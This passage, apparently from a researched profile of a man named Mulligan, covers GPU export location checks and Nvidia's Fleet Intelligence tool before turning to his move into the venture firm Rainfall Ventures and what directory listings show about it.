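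Mulligan hoped location checks would make sales easier, but for these countries the rule does almost the opposite. Location checks may still make sales easier under the rule. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, complained that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval. It is not yet clear whether the department will accept the tool as a reason to grant licences.

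### Rainfall Ventures

Mulligan had meanwhile moved into venture capital. Rainfall Ventures, founded in 2011, invests in early-stage companies and has offices in New York and Los Angeles. According to Gilion's *Rainfall Ventures*, the firm has backed more than 100 companies in over ten countries, including the share-trading app Robinhood and the website builder Webflow.

The firm calls itself a generalist. Employbl's *Rainfall Ventures Funding & Investors* lists its main interests as Web3 (online services built on blockchains), financial technology, business software, tools for programmers, gaming and digital health. AI is not listed, though the firm could invest in it under any of those headings.

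Private Equity International's *Rainfall Ventures* lists Mulligan as an investor based in New York. The entry is undated, but the page shows a fund that opened in November 2025, so the page dates from then or later. Such directories can be slow to remove people who leave, so the entry does not show whether Mulligan was still there in 2026. None of these listings connects Mulligan with a particular investment, and the date of the move was not found.
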